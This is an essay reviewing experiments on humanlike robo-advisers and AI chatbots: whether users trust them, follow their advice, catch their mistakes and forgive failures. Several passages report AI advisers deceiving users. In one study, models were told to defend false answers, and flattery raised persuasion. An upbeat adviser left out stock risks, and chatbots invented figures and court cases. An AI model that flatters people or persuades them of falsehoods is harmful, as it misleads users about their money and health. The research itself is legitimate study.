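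People trusted the robots more than the website, and those who had met a robot were more likely to choose machine management. Kaiser and colleagues describe the effect as small. Robots that made eye contact scored between 0.13 and 0.22 points higher on five 7-point ratings, including trust and competence, but eye contact made no significant difference to the amount people invested. The researchers close by telling consumers that people tend to "trust and follow" humanlike AI more. Their results support the claim about trust, but their only evidence that people follow humanlike AI more is the choice of manager, since they did not report whether people accepted particular recommendations.

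The results for automatic advice in Back and colleagues' trading game fit this pattern. Participants apparently followed the humanlike adviser no more closely than the plain one, even though they were playing for money and the advice was correct.

### Giving a robo-adviser a name

A name is among the cheapest human features a firm can add, and the evidence on names is the most contradictory. In their first experiment, Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha (2021), in *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments*, found that investors were more likely to rely on a robo-adviser without a name, but more likely to rely on a human adviser whose name they knew.

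The blog post *Don’t name your robo-adviser* adds that the participants were 108 students and the robo-adviser was named Charles. With four combinations of adviser and name, each group had only about 27 people. The post's author, a former colleague of the UBS economist Daniel Kalt, is unsure whether he would trust the bank's animated double of Kalt. He suspects a humanised robo-adviser makes people feel cheated.

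In a second experiment, Hodge and colleagues varied how complex the adviser's task seemed. People again relied less on a named robo-adviser than on an unnamed one when the task seemed complex, but they relied more on the named one when it seemed simple. According to the blog post, the simple task was deciding whether to rebalance a portfolio, which means restoring its original mix after some investments have grown faster than others.

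In an earlier version of the research, *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments* (2018), participants learned that the recommendation had done worse than other options. Their reliance on later advice then fell most for the less humanlike robo-adviser and the more humanlike human adviser. People had been most likely to follow these two advisers initially, so reliance on them had more room to fall, and the result doesn't establish that a name protects software from blame. A fair comparison would start with people who relied equally on the named and unnamed advisers.

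In a partial replication for the thesis *UX in AI*, Szeli (2020) showed people a simulated portfolio that was losing value and asked them at five points whether to hold or sell. Some participants were customers of Ginmon, a German robo-adviser, and others had never used such a service. Naming a human manager made participants hold for longer, while naming an algorithm made only those who did not use robo-advisers sell sooner. People with experience of the software may pay less attention to its name because they have better evidence to go on. Holding a falling portfolio is often but not always sensible, so Szeli's measure is closer to patience than to good judgement.

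*Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky that found the opposite. The researchers asked people in relationships to imagine inheriting $10,000 and choosing between a safer fund and a riskier one. An adviser then recommended switching to the other fund, and participants rated how likely they were to follow the advice.

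In the first experiment (301 participants), people were more willing to switch on their partner's advice than on a robo-adviser's. In the second (298 participants), the researchers added a robo-adviser called "Alex". People were about as willing to follow Alex as they were to follow their partner, and significantly less willing to follow the unnamed robo-adviser. Affective trust was the main predictor of their answers. In two further experiments (445 and 376 participants), a partner who had used AI to prepare the advice was as persuasive as one who had not, while AI on its own remained less persuasive.

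The result for Alex is less alarming than it sounds, because participants only said what they would do in an imagined situation. People would probably think harder before actually moving $10,000 on an unfamiliar program's advice. The choice also had no right answer. Like the portfolios in Hildebrand and Bergner's Study 3, the advice always went against the participant's stated preference, but someone who slightly prefers the safer fund can reasonably be persuaded to choose the riskier one. Hermann warns that designers should not try to maximise trust, because people may then rely too heavily on flawed advice.

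A name can also suggest a gender. *Give me a human!* (Plotkina, Orkut and Karageyim, 2024) tested machinelike, humanoid and fully humanlike robo-advisers, in male and female versions, on 223 people. Participants preferred the fully humanlike adviser only when it was male. They preferred it because they saw it as more competent and persuasive. In a separate study of 206 people, emphasising that the adviser was gender-neutral weakened the effect of human-likeness on trust.

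Plotkina and colleagues measured trust and related impressions, not whether people followed advice. They split 223 people across six versions, an average of about 37 per group, which is few for a claim that depends on both gender and human-likeness. They told Qorus, in *The human side of AI financial advice* (2026), that people judge the adviser as well as the advice. If people judge a male figure as more competent at finance, a firm could gain trust by exploiting that stereotype without improving its advice.

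### Why the results conflict

The experiments changed different things, and sorting them by the change removes part of the conflict.

| What changed | Experiment | Effect on following or investing |
|---|---|---|
| Form replaced by friendly chat | Hildebrand and Bergner, Study 2 | 7 points more of the money invested |
| Form replaced by friendly chat | Hildebrand and Bergner, Study 3 | 33 points more acceptance of unsuitable portfolios |
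| Form replaced by friendly chat | Hildebrand and Bergner, Study 4 | 9 points more in active funds |
| Level of humanlike design | Morana and colleagues | Indirect increase, through trust |
| Verbal and visual cues | Adam and colleagues | Indirect increase, through social presence |
| Colours, smileys and informal language | Breuer and colleagues | Slight increase, weak evidence |
| Eye contact | Kaiser and colleagues | No significant change in the amount invested |
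| Name, picture and natural language, with automatic advice | Back and colleagues | No difference in trading |
| Name alone | Hodge and colleagues | Decrease for complex tasks, increase for simple ones |
| Name alone | Alex, reported by Dolan | Increase in stated willingness |

The clear increases in actual choices come from replacing a form with a chat. A conversation occupies users for several minutes and responds to each answer, whereas they may barely notice a name. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, giving the adviser a name did not even make it seem more human. Hildebrand and Bergner's finding that people accept more from a friendly conversation than from a form is therefore compatible with Hodge and colleagues' finding that a name on its own can backfire.

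This doesn't explain why people responded badly to Charles and well to Alex, since both were only names. Gender is a poor explanation, because Plotkina and colleagues' results suggest that a male name such as Charles would have an advantage and a neutral one such as Alex a disadvantage, which is the opposite of what happened.

Task complexity is a better explanation. Alex recommended one of two funds, and that choice may have seemed as simple as the rebalancing decision for which Hodge and colleagues' participants preferred a named adviser. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has reported how complex people thought Alex's task was. The setting could also matter. Participants in the Alex experiment were in relationships, and the scenario concerned a decision that couples often share, so a warm, personal adviser may have seemed more appropriate than it would in a test of portfolio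 skills.

A human name might be a handicap for complex work because people expect precision from a machine, and the name makes them think of human error. The 2018 working paper gives this idea some support, since differences in the adviser's credibility helped to explain whom people followed. Evidence from other experiments is less favourable. Plotkina and colleagues' participants saw the humanlike male adviser as more competent, and Reani and colleagues found that human cues had no significant effect on cognitive trust. Back and colleagues borrowed the name Charles from Hodge and colleagues for an adviser that tracked six assets and recommended trades. Although this is not a simple task, people did not trust Charles significantly less than the plain version.

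A name may therefore damage credibility only under narrow conditions, such as when people know little else about the adviser. In Hodge and colleagues' experiment, the name was the only humanlike feature that varied, whereas Back and colleagues' participants could talk to Charles and see how his recommendations turned out over ten rounds. The small groups in Hodge and colleagues' first experiment are another reason not to treat the effect as a general rule. Their second experiment and Szeli's results give the effect some support, but neither shows that it holds for every task or user.

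Differences in measurement also matter, though they don't fully explain why the results differ. If humanlike design changed only what people say they would do, its effects should disappear when money is at stake. Hildebrand and Bergner found a modest effect in Study 2, where one participant won real money. But each player had only about a one in 309 chance of winning, and an 8% profit on all the coins would have earned the winner $80, so the average player stood to gain about 26 cents. In the experiments that paid every participant according to their results, human cues had weak effects or none. Kaiser and colleagues and Back and colleagues found no significant change in the amount invested or in trading, and Breuer and colleagues found only a slight change in advice-taking.

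Payment isn't the only difference, however. Those three experiments also changed the adviser less than replacing a form with a chat does. To separate the effect of payment from the effect of the larger change, someone would have to repeat Study 3 with real consequences for participants who accept an unsuitable portfolio.

Reading about an adviser may also have less effect than using one. In *Differences in Investment Behavior*, an online experiment with 165 Americans, participants evaluated scenarios with a static robo-adviser, a conversational one or a human. Trust and perceived risk did not differ significantly among the three. Hildebrand and Bergner found large effects on affective trust, but those seem to have come from the back-and-forth of a conversation, which a description lacks. The sample was also small for comparing three advisers under both positive and negative wording. Financially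 literate participants saw the conversational adviser as riskier when the wording was negative, so some users may be warier of conversational advisers than others are.

### From scripted advisers to language models

Most of these advisers followed a script. Hildebrand and Bergner's chat asked the same questions as the form and acknowledged the answers, but it could not discuss the portfolio it recommended. Charles, the adviser in Back and colleagues' study, could answer only a limited range of questions. A language model can do much more, which could make people more or less likely to accept bad advice.

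Study 3's 73.4% acceptance rate is a poor guide to how often people would accept an unsuitably risky portfolio from ChatGPT, because the study's scripted adviser could neither correct its recommendation nor defend it when questioned. If a cautious investor is offered a portfolio with 85% in stocks and asks, "Isn't that too risky for me?", a scripted adviser may have no answer, and she is left with her doubt. A language model could correct the recommendation and propose a safer portfolio. It could also generate a fluent explanation of why young investors should hold stocks, which might lead her to accept the original portfolio.

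The existing experiments with language models don't fill this gap. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that a warmer, more humanlike version of GPT-4o did not receive more money in a trust game, but the game involved no advice. Colombatto and colleagues measured whether people changed their answers, and found that those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed it more. If that link is causal, a model's apparent understanding of a client's situation could be more persuasive than its name or emoticons.

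The relevant comparison also depends on the firm. A bank that replaces its questionnaire with a chatbot is making roughly the change that Hildebrand and Bergner tested, and it should expect clients to accept more of the software's recommendations, including mistaken ones. A company that already has a conversational adviser is choosing between a warmer manner and a plainer one, and there is much weaker evidence that this choice affects what people do with their money.

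## Whether users notice when the adviser is wrong

Some people who follow bad advice don't notice the mistake, while others suspect one and follow the advice anyway. Counting how many people followed the advice doesn't distinguish these two groups. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on false answers from AI systems and distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Nearly every study in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification.

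### From suspicion to refusal

To avoid following bad advice, a user has to suspect a fault, have a standard to judge the advice by, check the advice against it and then overrule the adviser. Suppose a chatbot tells the cautious heir to put 85% of her $40,000 in stocks. To protect herself, she has to wonder whether that is too much, know roughly what a cautious portfolio looks like, compare the recommendation with it and turn the recommendation down.

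Because she has to complete every step, her chance of catching the mistake is a product:

chance of catching a mistake = P(suspects) × P(has a standard) × P(checks) × P(overrules)

Each probability assumes that she has completed the steps before it. With invented values of 60%, 50%, 70% and 80%, she would catch about 17% of mistakes. If a humanlike manner lowered each value by a tenth, she would catch about 11%, or a third fewer. Small effects on each step could therefore combine into a large one, even if an experiment on any single step was too small to detect a change.

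A humanlike manner could reduce suspicion by making advice feel like ordinary conversation. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people cooperating in a conversation rarely question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. Many mistakes give them no reason to check. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* imagines Suzy, a 63-year-old retiree who asks a chatbot when to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. The chatbot gives her a calm, confident answer that may have ignored her spouse's age and poor health. These can change the best time to claim, but rereading the answer wouldn't show her if it had left them out.

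Being good with technology doesn't always help users notice a chatbot's errors. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes an American medical student, one of the more technically proficient people in the study, who asked a chatbot for investing advice. It took a long exchange for him to realise that it had invented a key figure.

A conversation with an AI can change the beliefs users judge its advice against, even though a friendly manner can't remove what they already know. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two experiments (295 and 242 people) in which participants chose a medication after reading standardised information and a reply from an AI. More severe false claims in the reply changed how participants understood one of the risks. Users who then check the advice against their own beliefs are partly checking it against what the AI told them.

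The easiest way to check advice in a chat is to ask the adviser whether it is sure. A patient, sympathetic reply might make the heir feel she has checked, even though she hasn't consulted an independent source. She may also find it awkward to overrule an adviser that has just sounded kind, since people are often polite to computers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people worked with a language model whose answers contained planted falsehoods. Those who relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs and to accept false claims despite hesitating, so they may have had suspicions they didn't act on.

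If a humanlike manner raises users' trust, it could affect how they respond to both wrong and correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and rejected more correct advice when it was low (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations use averages at each level of trust, which hide much of the variation between people, so a single person's trust predicts their mistakes less well than the figures suggest.

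Humanlike design could also make users more likely to notice mistakes. Users who feel at ease may ask a question that exposes a mistake, and a human name may remind them that advisers can be wrong.

### A cheerful adviser and a careful one

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could judge stocks and a language-model adviser after talking to it. They used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model much weaker than the best ones available in 2026. They recruited 64 people interested in investing and kept valid data from 60.

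Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious investor who wants regular dividends. The story implied three preferences, and the adviser asked questions to discover them. The adviser then discussed four stocks, one at a time, and the participant ranked them. A financial expert had already scored each stock by how many of the preferences it met, so the researchers could compare the participant's ranking with a correct one.

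They measured agreement with the expert using Spearman's rank correlation. For four stocks without ties, it is

correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank ÷ 10)

A participant who matches the expert's ranking scores 1, one who swaps two neighbouring stocks scores 0.8, and one who reverses the order scores −1. Random rankings score 0 on average.

In the personalisation study, 29 people used both a generic adviser and a personalised one, which received a summary of the preferences it had discovered. In the personality study, 31 other people used two personalised advisers with different personalities. The researchers counted preferences as captured if the adviser got more than half of them right.

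| Adviser | Everyone | Preferences captured | Preferences not captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.110 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.310 | 0.481 | −0.228 |
| Personalised and extroverted | 0.122 | 0.243 | −0.286 |
| Personalised and conscientious | 0.26 | 0.365 | −0.025 |

People ranked the stocks significantly better when the personalised adviser had captured their preferences (0.481) than when it had missed them (−0.228) or when they used the generic adviser (0.110). Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser that gets people's preferences wrong actively directs them to the wrong stocks.

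That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The reported averages imply that the −0.228 comes from only seven or eight people, and the adviser did not miss preferences at random. For example, some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, which would probably have led them both to mislead the adviser and to rank the stocks badly without it.

Participants rated the generic and personalised advisers almost identically. On 7-point scales, trust in the adviser's competence averaged 5.69 for both. Emotional trust, measured by asking whether people felt content to rely on the adviser, averaged 5.10 for the generic one and 5.24 for the personalised one. The only significant difference was that people thought the personalised adviser gave them more of the knowledge they needed.

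The researchers did not report separate ratings from people whose preferences the adviser had missed, but those ratings can be calculated from the published averages. These eight people gave both the personalised and generic advisers 5.0 for emotional trust, and rated the personalised one lower for understanding their needs (5.25 against 5.75). Eight people are too few to establish anything, but we would expect this pattern if users vaguely sense that advice doesn't fit them and trust the adviser anyway.

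The personality study is more directly about humanlike design. People ranked the stocks worse when they talked to the extroverted adviser than when they talked to the conscientious one (0.122 against 0.26), but they were more willing to use the extroverted one (5.46 against 4.89, p = 0.005). The 17 people whose preferences both advisers had captured also had more emotional trust in the extroverted one (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034). The study made 14 such comparisons, so the trust result could easily be due to chance.

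The difference in ranking is even less certain, and the researchers don't report it as significant. If everyone had ranked the stocks at random, the gap between two averages of 31 people would have a standard error of about 0.15, slightly more than the observed gap. The study therefore gives good evidence that people preferred the cheerful adviser but only weak evidence that they made worse choices with it.

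The two advisers also gave different advice. The extroverted one used more positive words, and the researchers found from reading the conversations that it overlooked serious drawbacks of the stocks. They had also instructed it to be low in conscientiousness, which may explain the omissions. The experiment therefore can't show whether a cheerful manner makes people less likely to notice a given mistake. But it points to a risk that scripted advisers don't have. A firm that tells a language model to sound upbeat may also change what the model says about risk, and customers may like the changed advice.

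Satisfaction can be misleading outside finance too. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose cars using either a language model or ordinary search. Participants were more satisfied with the language model even when their decisions were less accurate.

### Advisers that were wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. The experiments did not vary how human the adviser seemed, so their results concern conversation with AI in general.

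Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

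In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. The last question was one they had felt unsure about, and the adviser persuaded 95% of them if it had been right four times, 80% if it had been right twice and 61% if it had always been wrong. Even 61% was significantly more than the researchers would expect if unsure people changed their minds by chance. In Experiment 2, another 128 students did the same without learning the answers, and the adviser's record made no difference, with 90%, 88% and 89% persuaded, respectively.

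Experiment 3 (420 students) made it harder for the adviser to change participants' minds. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly decided who received feedback. For some participants, they also replaced the conversation with a hint, a single message that stated an answer without reasons. The table gives the share of participants who abandoned their correct answer.

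| Adviser's record | Feedback | After a conversation | After a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Feedback helped people resist an adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 48% of people still gave up a correct answer on that adviser's advice. The figure for an adviser that had always been right was 38%, which is not significantly different, so people hadn't learned whether their adviser was reliable.

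The 67% in the top row is also a rate of mistakes. Feedback had shown these participants that the adviser was reliable, and most of them then followed it when it was wrong. Following it wasn't necessarily foolish, because their own confidence was a poor guide. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. But the result shows that a good record helps users judge the adviser without helping them spot its occasional mistakes.

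Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of participants and hints persuaded 17%. The difference fits Hildebrand and Bergner's finding that people accept more unsuitable portfolios after a chat than after a form. But the hints contained no arguments, so the difference may have little to do with the social side of conversation.

Conversation also helped people tell good advice from bad. On the first four questions, participants without feedback who disagreed with the adviser adopted its answer in 81% of conversations when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, a discrimination of 0.33. With hints, they followed 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the false ones, a discrimination of −0.07. People were more likely to follow an adviser that could argue, but they could also recognise when its arguments were weak.

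This advantage depended on how confident people were in their own answers. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones for people who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive for those who were 50% confident. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to judge it.

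Noticing mistakes also did not make people much warier of following the adviser. In Experiment 2, participants rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale), but were just as likely to follow it on the last question. In Experiment 1, participants received feedback and rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% still followed it.

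Challenging the adviser sometimes worked. When the models argued for a false answer and the participant initially disagreed, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (which replaced it in Experiment 4) together gave up their position in 11% of conversations. Models that gave up persuaded 8% of the participants who had disagreed, compared with 71% for models that did not. But GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had told the models to defend false answers, so an adviser without that instruction may be much easier to correct when it is wrong.

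### Human advisers and flattery

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. The researchers used the same method to assign every adviser an answer to defend. They gave feedback to everyone seeking advice and did not tell them whether their adviser was a person. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65%.

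| Adviser in the last conversation | Persuaded after a perfect record | Persuaded after a mixed record | Persuaded when the adviser was right | Persuaded when the adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% | 78% | 63% |
| Human | 51% | 45% | 65% | 33% |

People followed more of the bad advice from GPT-5 than from human advisers. Discrimination was 0.15 with GPT-5 and 0.32 with a human, although the difference was not statistically significant. The human advisers were not experts and often did not know the answer, so they may have been worse at defending a false one. Their messages were also a quarter as long as GPT-5's. A trained financial salesperson might have been much more convincing.

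The experiment provides little evidence about whether seeming human matters, because 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 realised that it was an AI. GPT-5 persuaded 89% of the nine people who thought it was human and 69% of the rest, but the difference was not significant. About half of the people with human advisers thought they were talking to an AI, and this made almost no difference to whether they changed their answers.

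Of the humanlike habits in these experiments, flattery had the clearest link to persuasion. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against those of human readers. When an AI adviser flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how the participant had begun. At those odds, a participant with a 50% chance of changing their answer without flattery would have about a 71% chance with it.

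The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the difference. The adviser may have flattered people who already seemed open to its view. Other friendly behaviour did not show the same link. Advisers that acknowledged the participant's view, with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that", tended to be less successful, perhaps because they did so when participants resisted.

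Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and they might have been more careful with their own savings. People who rated themselves as more expert answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly more resistant.

### Why investment results teach users so little

Jones and colleagues' participants could learn from feedback because it came at once and was always correct. Investors usually have to learn from returns, which depend on luck as well as advice. Suppose bad advice costs a client 1% a year compared with a suitable portfolio, and that chance makes the difference between the two vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After T years, the standard error of the average difference is 5 ÷ √T. For the 1% loss to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing an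 effect from chance, the client needs

T = (2 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 100 years

Even after a century, she would have only about an even chance of seeing a loss that large in her own results, because her average could fall on either side of 1%. The calculation assumes that the years are independent and that she knows what the suitable portfolio would have earned. If she instead compares her returns with a fixed target, and they vary by 15 points a year, the answer is 900 years.

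Bad advice often appears to work over shorter periods. Under the original assumptions, the client would do better with the bad advice than with the suitable portfolio in about 42% of single years and about 19% of 20-year periods. But the cost can still be large. Over 20 years, $40,000 grows to about $106,000 at 5% a year and about $88,000 at 4%.

A firm is much better placed than a single client to notice when its adviser is wrong. If clients' results vary independently, 100 clients provide as much evidence in one year as one client does in 100 years. In practice, clients with similar investments tend to gain and lose together, so the firm would need more than 100 clients to get that much evidence in a year.

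Some financial mistakes are much easier to find than others. A client can read about a 1% annual fee in the fund's documents before investing. Budgeting errors, such as those in OpenAI's sample savings plan, also show up quickly, often within a month. Users are least likely to notice mistakes about risk or the choice of investments, where the outcome depends on the market and there may be no single figure to check.

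### Medical and legal advice

Medicine has larger experiments, but they don't always measure whether people catch mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. On their own, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than people using their usual sources.

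The result was sometimes due to participants missing good advice, since the models could usually name the right condition when tested alone. Participants may have left out important symptoms or failed to recognise the correct answer among several suggestions. The models in the trial are now old, but a better model would not necessarily fix either problem.

A general warning may not work even on people with medical training. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, medical students took about as much diagnostic advice from ChatGPT whether or not they saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Missing information is a particular danger, as with Suzy's pension advice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI-written clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted,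 yet two-thirds of the students who used them found them helpful as a first draft. The students may have noticed the gaps and filled them in, which a reader who had not met the patient could not do.

Citing a court case that doesn't exist is a common and unambiguous mistake. Lawyers can catch it in minutes by looking up the case, and they risk punishment if they don't. Yet courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. An early, well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* in New York in 2023. By 14 May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations, according to Blanchard and colleagues.

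These lawyers had the knowledge and tools to find the mistakes, so they most likely didn't check. But the database can't show how common this is, because it leaves out lawyers who caught an invented case before filing, as well as mistakes that nobody ever found. In court, the judge and the opposing side have reasons to look for mistakes, while a person choosing a pension usually has nobody else checking the advice.

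### Experiments that vary the manner and count the mistakes

None of this evidence shows whether a humanlike manner itself makes people miss more mistakes. To test that, researchers need to present the same mix of good and bad advice in both more and less humanlike ways. Very few have done so, and their published results don't show that a humanlike manner makes people worse at catching mistakes.

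*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) comes closest to testing whether users notice when the adviser is wrong. Participants recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing website read short profiles and predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They then saw the predictions of three AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answers. In the humanlike version, each adviser had a photograph of a face, a name and a conversational style.

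The table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority of the advisers switched to its answer.

| Task | Version | Follows good advice | Follows bad advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Plain | 65% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Income | Humanlike | 64% | 57% | 0.07 |
| Reoffending | Plain | 43% | 32% | 0.11 |
| Reoffending | Humanlike | 46% | 26% | 0.20 |
| Dating | Plain | 48% | 42% | 0.06 |
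| Dating | Humanlike | 55% | 44% | 0.11 |

People were slightly better at telling good advice from bad with the humanlike advisers in all three tasks, but Tsuchiya and Baba found no significant differences in accuracy or in how often people followed good or bad advice. With only about 30 people in each group, the margin of error for the share of bad advice followed is roughly 16 to 20 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a considerable effect in either direction. Tsuchiya and Baba also took the plain groups from an earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning people to the two versions.

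Some participants seemed to feel social pressure. One complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy". In the income task, people who felt more pressure from the humanlike advisers switched more often (a correlation of 0.42), but there was no such link with the plain advisers. On average, though, people in that task said they trusted their own predictions more when the advisers were humanlike. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that faces and names may have weakened the authority people grant computers on numerical questions.

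In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a difficult quiz with a polite chatbot, a neutral chatbot or no help. The chatbots differed only in politeness, and both gave plausible but false answers to 9 of the 30 questions. Students with the polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting the false answers and somewhat more reluctant to accept its answers in general.

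Pak and colleagues' explanation is that a neutral tone can seem slightly rude and make people doubt themselves, which leads them to depend more on the software. The wording of the answers may also have contributed, because the researchers used AI to make them polite and it sometimes changed more than the tone. One false answer credited Hearst Castle in California to an invented Italian architect, and the polite version ended with the statement that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which might have made students suspicious. The students also learned after each question whether they had been right, so the experiment doesn't show how politeness would affect people when feedback takes years.

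Earlier research on politeness has produced mixed results. Pak and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment by Parasuraman and Miller in which people trusted polite but unreliable automation about as much as rude but reliable automation, and performed about as well with it. Later studies only sometimes reproduced such benefits. A newer experiment by Guyton and colleagues found that ruder automation improved performance when more of the thinking was automated.

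The humanlike phrase "I'm not sure, but..." may help people catch mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which people were less likely to agree too readily with an AI system that used it. Unlike a smiling photograph, the phrase signals that the answer may be wrong.

Finance lacks an experiment in which a plain and a humanlike adviser give identical recommendations, some suitable and some not, to people with money at stake. Recording only what participants accepted would not explain any difference between the advisers. Researchers could also ask participants whether they had doubts, test whether they knew what a suitable portfolio looked like, and log whether they opened the fund documents or only asked the adviser to confirm its answer. Liu and colleagues' study shows that researchers can use such logs to see how people handle false answers while they work.

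## How users react after the advice has failed

Noticing that advice has failed protects users only if they then respond sensibly. They may forgive too readily and keep following software that will go on making mistakes, or abandon a sound adviser because the market fell.

A wrong recommendation should affect her trust very differently from a good one that turns out badly. Suppose the heir with $40,000 thinks her adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. To invent some figures, a good adviser makes unsuitable recommendations 10% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. Clients lose money in 25% of years with a good adviser and in 30% with a poor one. If she sees one recommendation that she knows is unsuitable, then

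P(good adviser) = (0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 20%

If instead she has one losing year, then

P(good adviser) = (0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 45%

An unsuitable recommendation should greatly reduce a user's trust even if it happened to make money, while a losing year should hardly change it. But users are much more likely to notice the losing year.

Human cues might make users too forgiving or too harsh when advice fails. People may make allowances for software that seems human because they expect people to make occasional mistakes. But they may also expect more of it and blame it more when it falls short. Each prediction has some experimental support.

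### When human cues cushion the loss of trust

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, found the more forgiving reaction. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents held up better, especially when there was more uncertainty. The researchers call this trust resilience.

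The advice in these experiments was getting worse, so participants whose trust in the avatar was more resilient were slower to respond to evidence that they should stop trusting it. Resilient trust would help an investor whose adviser was sound and had only had a bad year.

A later attempt to reproduce the effect largely failed. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants made a guess, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and then to 0%. The decline in trust varied by agent, but there was little evidence of resilience for any of them. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each participant saw only six from each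 agent at each level of accuracy, which left little time to form an attachment.

People may also keep saying they trust a humanlike agent without following more of its advice. *More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019) compared a computer, a virtual character and a human as partners in a joint task. Participants reported more trust in the more humanlike partners, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they followed it.

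The agents in *Almost Human* (2016) differed in both appearance and behaviour, but appearance alone may have little effect. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, an automated aid had a picture of either a humanoid robot or a disembodied camera eye. The researchers predicted that the robot might seem more trustworthy but would not help people judge when to use its advice, because a picture doesn't show when the aid will be wrong. As the title indicates, they concluded that meaningful communication helps people match their trust to an aid's reliability, and that a superficial resemblance to a person does not.

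### When human cues add to the blame

*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) found the harsher reaction among angry customers. In its experiments, people imagined having a problem with a camera they wanted for a trip. In the version designed to make them angry, customer service had also put them on hold and passed them between representatives. Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a picture and used the word "I". Most chats ended with the software saying that a representative would be in touch, leaving the problem unsolved.

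| Rating | Participants | Plain chatbot | "Jamie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chat (1–5) | Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Opinion of the company (1–7) | Angry | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy (1–7) | Angry | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Expected effectiveness, before the chat (1–7) | Angry and neutral | 4.94 | 5.50 |
| Judged effectiveness, after the chat (1–7) | Angry and neutral | 4.09 | 3.88 |

The first three rows come from separate experiments with 197, 365 and 171 participants, and the last two rows also come from the third experiment. People in a neutral mood didn't penalise Jamie. In another experiment, which made people sad instead of angry, they were more satisfied with Jamie than with the plain chatbot (2.53 against 1.90). When the chatbot solved the problem, angry customers thought equally well of the company with either version.

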